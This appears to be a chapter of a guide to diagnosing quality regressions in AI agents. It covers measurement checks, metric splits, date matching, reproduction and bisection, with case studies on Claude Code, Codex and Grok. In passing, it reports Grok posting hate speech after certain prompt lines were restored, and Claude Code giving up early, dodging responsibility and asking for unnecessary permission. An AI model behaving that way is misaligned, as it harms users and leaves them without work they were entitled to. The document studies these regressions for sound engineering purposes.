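For the refund shop, a mixed plan would work best. It could run a two-week factorial test of Changes A and B, with 5% of accounts in each changed combination the first week and equal groups the second. Once both protections were in place, it could test Change C in a 16-day canary. The measurements would take 30 days instead of 48, and the shop would find the problem with the identity details during the first week. However, the factorial test could miss a smaller interaction affecting fraud. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 fraudulent refunds per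 1,000 sessions, half the size of the one in the earlier table, would take about four times as many sessions, or more than five weeks of equal groups.

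## Finding the cause when a metric has already moved

A team may notice a decline only after several changes have reached everyone, when no control group is left. Suppose the refund shop's task completion has fallen from 82% to 79%, and eight changes went live over the past month. If customers are being harmed, the shop should restore the baseline at once, but keep the logs and a test copy of the faulty configuration. It can then look for the cause in six steps:

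1. Check that the way of measuring has not changed.
2. Split the metric by version, model and user group.
3. List everything that changed before or during the decline.
4. Reproduce the fault on the exact build that customers use.
5. Reverse the changes, one at a time or by halves, until the fault disappears.
6. Switch the suspected change back on in a test and see whether the fault returns.

### Checking the measurement

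In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, complained that Claude Code had become worse at complex engineering. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that her analysis of more than 6,800 sessions linked the decline to the February arrival of a setting called "thinking redaction".

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that this setting only hid the model's reasoning. But it also kept the reasoning out of the transcripts stored on users' computers, so anyone who analysed those transcripts would find less reasoning, even if the model was reasoning as much as before.

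The decline was still real. Laurenzo's team had also counted the times the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and the count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but for other reasons.

A change of reviewers can hide a movement just as easily, as happened when a stricter reviewer began scoring micro1's interviewing agent.

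### Splitting the metric

An overall rate can fall even if the agent performs as before. Suppose the refund agent completes 85% of refunds under $100 and 70% of larger ones. If larger refunds grow from 20% to 40% of requests, perhaps after a sale of expensive goods, overall completion falls from 82% to 79%. If the shop split the metric by refund size, it would see that both completion rates were unchanged and could stop looking for a faulty change.

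The split is possible only if the logs record the model and the other settings. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied AI models that repair the files used to set up cloud computing, and measured how often a repair made a previously passing security check fail. The rate seemed to depend on the prompting strategy, but many logs didn't record which model had run. Among the runs where the researchers could identify the model, Gemini accounted for 79% with one strategy, 73% with another and 46% with a third. The strategies with a larger share of Gemini runs also did better on security. Elsewhere in the study, Gemini had done far better than Mistral, so the apparent effect of the prompt may have come from the model. The researchers drew no causal conclusion about prompting.

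Even the gap between the models depended on how a broken check was defined. Mistral did about 17 times worse than Gemini under the standard definition, but neither model broke any checks under a stricter one.

A single user's records can sometimes rule out a suspected cause. Many people blamed Claude Code's mistakes on its lower default reasoning effort. Cherny examined five transcripts from one user and found that every request had used high effort, so the default couldn't have caused these mistakes. He pointed to adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned at length.

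### Listing the changes and matching their dates

The list should include changes by vendors and other teams, as well as the team's own releases. Recent changes are the best place to start. *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that, in three large software systems, the most recent 0.69% of changes had introduced half the bugs. But the list should also go back well before the decline, because a fault can have no visible effect until a later change exposes it.

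AWS recommends matching deployment times against shifts in quality metrics, and says that tying shifts to versions makes attribution "direct instead of inferred". That is reasonable if two versions run side by side and every session is logged with its version. With dates alone, attribution is still an inference, because, as Google warns about before/after comparisons, the same decline might have happened on the old version too.

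Dates are most useful for ruling changes out, since a change can't cause a decline that began before it reached users. For example, Laurenzo found that Claude's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February, and Cherny offered two explanations. The first was that adaptive thinking had become the default on 9 February, which is early enough to be a possible cause. The second was a lower default effort, but he dated that change to 3 March, which is too late to explain the drop.

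Dates can also be strong evidence when a service fails within minutes of a change, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. They are much weaker evidence for a gradual decline, especially if releases are frequent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At 18 a week, a release comes out about every nine hours, so any movement in a daily metric will have a release close to it. Users often blame the model for such declines, although the software around it may have updated itself without their noticing.

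When a metric moves just after a change, a team can test how strongly the timing points to that change by making the same comparison on dates when nothing changed, which Zhang and Esposito call placebo dates. They used days when the vendor publicly launched new voice models but micro1 stayed on its existing version. The refund shop could use past weeks without a release. If completion fell by 3 points or more in four of 40 such weeks, a similar fall would follow about one release in ten by chance.

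### Reproducing the fault

Employees often run test versions or have experimental features switched on, so they may never see the fault customers describe. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, it moved all its staff to the setup customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes. Tibo (2025) adds in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a new feedback command let engineers trace a problematic conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it.

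A fault can depend on the customer's circumstances as much as on the build. It may appear only in long sessions, with certain files or after a pause, so saved examples from customers are more useful than general complaints.

Running a task again may not recreate the session that went wrong. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) compared live reruns of agent tasks with replays of the recorded sessions. In 95% of replays, the model received no more than 1.18 times as much text as in the original session. For live reruns on one benchmark, the same limit was 4.98 times. The replays stayed close partly because the software reused the recorded tool results and made the model call tools where it had before. Replay therefore works well for investigating the servers that run a model, but it could hide a fault in how the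 agent chooses its tools. The team needs repeated live runs to find that kind of fault.

### Searching by halves

Once the shop can reproduce the fault, it can reverse its eight changes one at a time, which takes up to eight tests. If a single change is responsible, searching by halves is faster. Zeller, in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, gives an example in which change 7 is the culprit. The tester starts from the old version and adds changes in the order of their release:

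| Test | Changes switched on | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | No fault | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | No fault | 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | Fault | 7 |

Each test halves the number of possible causes, so 64 changes would take six tests. Zeller's program took a few hours to search 178,000 changed lines in a debugging tool and find the one change that had broken it. Recent changes are more often the cause, and *BISCEPTER* reduced the number of tests by about 26% on average by giving them more weight.

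Halving can go wrong if two changes cause a fault only in combination. Suppose changes 3 and 6 together cause the fault, and the shop tests small groups of changes on their own. Changes 1 to 4 cause no fault, so it suspects changes 5 to 8. Changes 5 and 6 cause no fault either, because change 3 is off. Change 7 also causes none on its own, so the shop blames change 8, which is harmless.

Adding changes in order gives a better answer. The fault appears when the shop adds change 6 to changes 1 to 5, so the shop blames change 6. Reversing change 6 removes the fault, but the shop may not realise that change 3 was also involved.

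Zeller's method tests each half of the changes separately. If neither half causes the fault alone, the cause must be a combination of changes from both. The method then searches each half while leaving the other half switched on. In his example, where the cause is changes 3 and 6 together, it finds both in seven tests.

Reversing one change at a time from the full set also works here, because reversing either change 3 or change 6 removes the fault. It fails when either of two changes is enough to cause the fault, because reversing one leaves the other in force and the fault still appears in all eight tests. Halving finds one of the two changes, and the shop can then reverse it and search again for the other.

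Some combinations won't run. If one of the eight changes added the tool that sends identity codes and another told the agent to use it, testing the instruction without the tool would produce a different fault. Zeller recommends keeping related changes together during the search. A team should avoid giving real customers a combination that removes a protection but leaves the permission that depends on it.

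Zeller's method depends on clear test results, but an agent's metrics are noisy. If each test is right 90% of the time, all three will be right only 73% of the time, and an early mistake sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. The shop should therefore use larger samples than usual. For a 3-point fall in completion, about 5,600 sessions in each group would make each test right about 98% of the time. The shop gets that many sessions in a little over half a day.

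If several changes each caused a small part of the fall, halving the set of changes will give confusing results, and a factorial test is a better choice.

### Switching the suspect back on

If completion recovers after the shop reverses a change, that doesn't prove the change caused the drop, because this is another before/after comparison. Teams tend to investigate when a metric is unusually low, and an unusually low metric often recovers by itself. To confirm the cause, the shop should switch the change back on for a random group of accounts, or on a test copy if the fault could harm customers, and keep everything else the same.

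The confirmation is more convincing if the fault appears only where the explanation predicts. For example, the higher approval limit should change completion only for refunds between $100 and $200.

### How three changes made Claude Code worse

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. At first it struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, executives initially attributed the complaints to deliberate changes meant to reduce delays and the amount of text the model processed. On 23 April the company published a fuller explanation, which named three changes:

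| Change | In force | Who was exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Tests before the release had shown slightly lower intelligence, and users complained afterwards |
| Caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour | Engineers found the faulty code |
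| Prompt line limiting the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | An ablation found a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The caching change was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after more than an hour idle, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every turn. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic also believes that the deletions made requests more expensive to process, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

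The company released the three changes weeks apart, but the lower effort and the caching bug overlapped for almost two weeks. They also affected different people, so someone who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions would have noticed neither. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's report, wrote that he had 11 idle sessions open and probably did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Across all users, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

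The two unrelated experiments, on message queuing and on the display of reasoning, made the caching bug harder to find. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had already gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff.

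Anthropic released the prompt line on the same day as Opus 4.7, along with other prompt changes, so its effect was confounded with the new model's. Users could easily have blamed the model for a decline. But the line also applied to Opus 4.6, so a decline among people who had stayed on that model would have pointed to a different cause.

Several weeks of tests before the release had found no harm from the line. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. The company doesn't say how many lines and evaluations it tried, which weakens the evidence because each extra comparison makes a false alarm more likely. However, the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance, and removing the line had little downside.

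Anthropic has good evidence that each change could do harm, but it hasn't shown how much of the decline each one caused. According to Nolan, the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines the effects of every cause, including any change in the team's own work, so nobody can work out from it how much each of the three changes contributed.

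The three changes may not fully explain the decline either. None of them was in force between 10 and 16 April, except for the caching bug on computers that hadn't yet updated. If they caused most of the decline, complaints should have fallen that week, but Anthropic published no comparison with earlier weeks. Its report also doesn't mention adaptive thinking, which Cherny had suspected in one user's case.

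Releasing changes separately is therefore not enough if their effects overlap in time. Anthropic could have kept a random 5% of users on high effort throughout March and early April. The caching bug would have affected those users as often as everyone else, so comparing the two groups would have isolated the effect of the lower effort even while both faults were active. The refund shop can likewise keep a small control group for each change until it has measured the effect, provided the delay doesn't leave those customers exposed to serious harm.

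Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the prompt line by line. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the agent less capable. It is improving its automated code review after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the caching bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not. These measures should catch more faults before they reach all users. But a gradual rollout provides a control group only until it is complete, and Anthropic didn't promise to keep one afterwards.

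### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The earliest, on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected only 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change, which seemed harmless.

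The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. It could make the model choose the wrong next word. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. When engineers fixed that problem and removed the workaround, the compiler fault appeared.

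In two of the three cases, a change caused most of its harm by exposing an older fault, so a list that began with the first complaints would have missed part of the cause.

Anthropic firmly established the routing error and the stray characters because it found the mistakes in its systems and could correct them. It confirmed that the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the fault. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

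### The prompt lines behind Grok's posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published offensive posts on X, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of how it found the cause. The company ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines that instructed Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

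This method was suitable, and much easier than what OpenAI could use after its sycophantic update of April 2025, because xAI could delete a line without retraining the model. But the quoted statement doesn't include the rate of offensive replies with and without each line. The evidence justifies removing all three lines, but it doesn't show whether one was mainly responsible or they did harm only in combination.

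### OpenAI's search for a Codex fault

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that began around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. A group of engineers spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. They concluded that several smaller problems had combined with changes in how people used the product, and found no single large fault.

OpenAI used statistical models to look for links between users' return rates and factors such as the model, software version, time of day and hardware. Older hardware stood out slightly, both in this analysis and in separate evaluations of each hardware type, so the company removed it. Evaluations also confirmed that answers got worse each time Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space, and Codex was doing this in more sessions than before. A bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer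 than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed to the complaints.

The team also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes. It found no regression, so it ruled these out as causes.

However, every tested version from 0.43 onwards contained a serious fault. On 30 September OpenAI had merged a security measure that removed certain settings from the programs Codex started, including those that tell a program where to find shared code libraries. This made no difference on most computers, but on some machines set up for scientific computing or graphics chips, programs couldn't find their fast libraries and silently used slow ones.

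In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named johnzfitch describes tracing the problem in January 2026 by matching the change to a cluster of complaints, then writing a short program that reproduced the fault. One calculation took 2.71 seconds with the settings missing and 0.24 seconds with them restored. OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold in its release notes. This is therefore the most firmly established cause in the Codex case, though only for the users it affected. According to the description of OpenAI's *fix*, the company had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. It removed the measure from the command-line program but kept it in a separate component that passes requests to the model.
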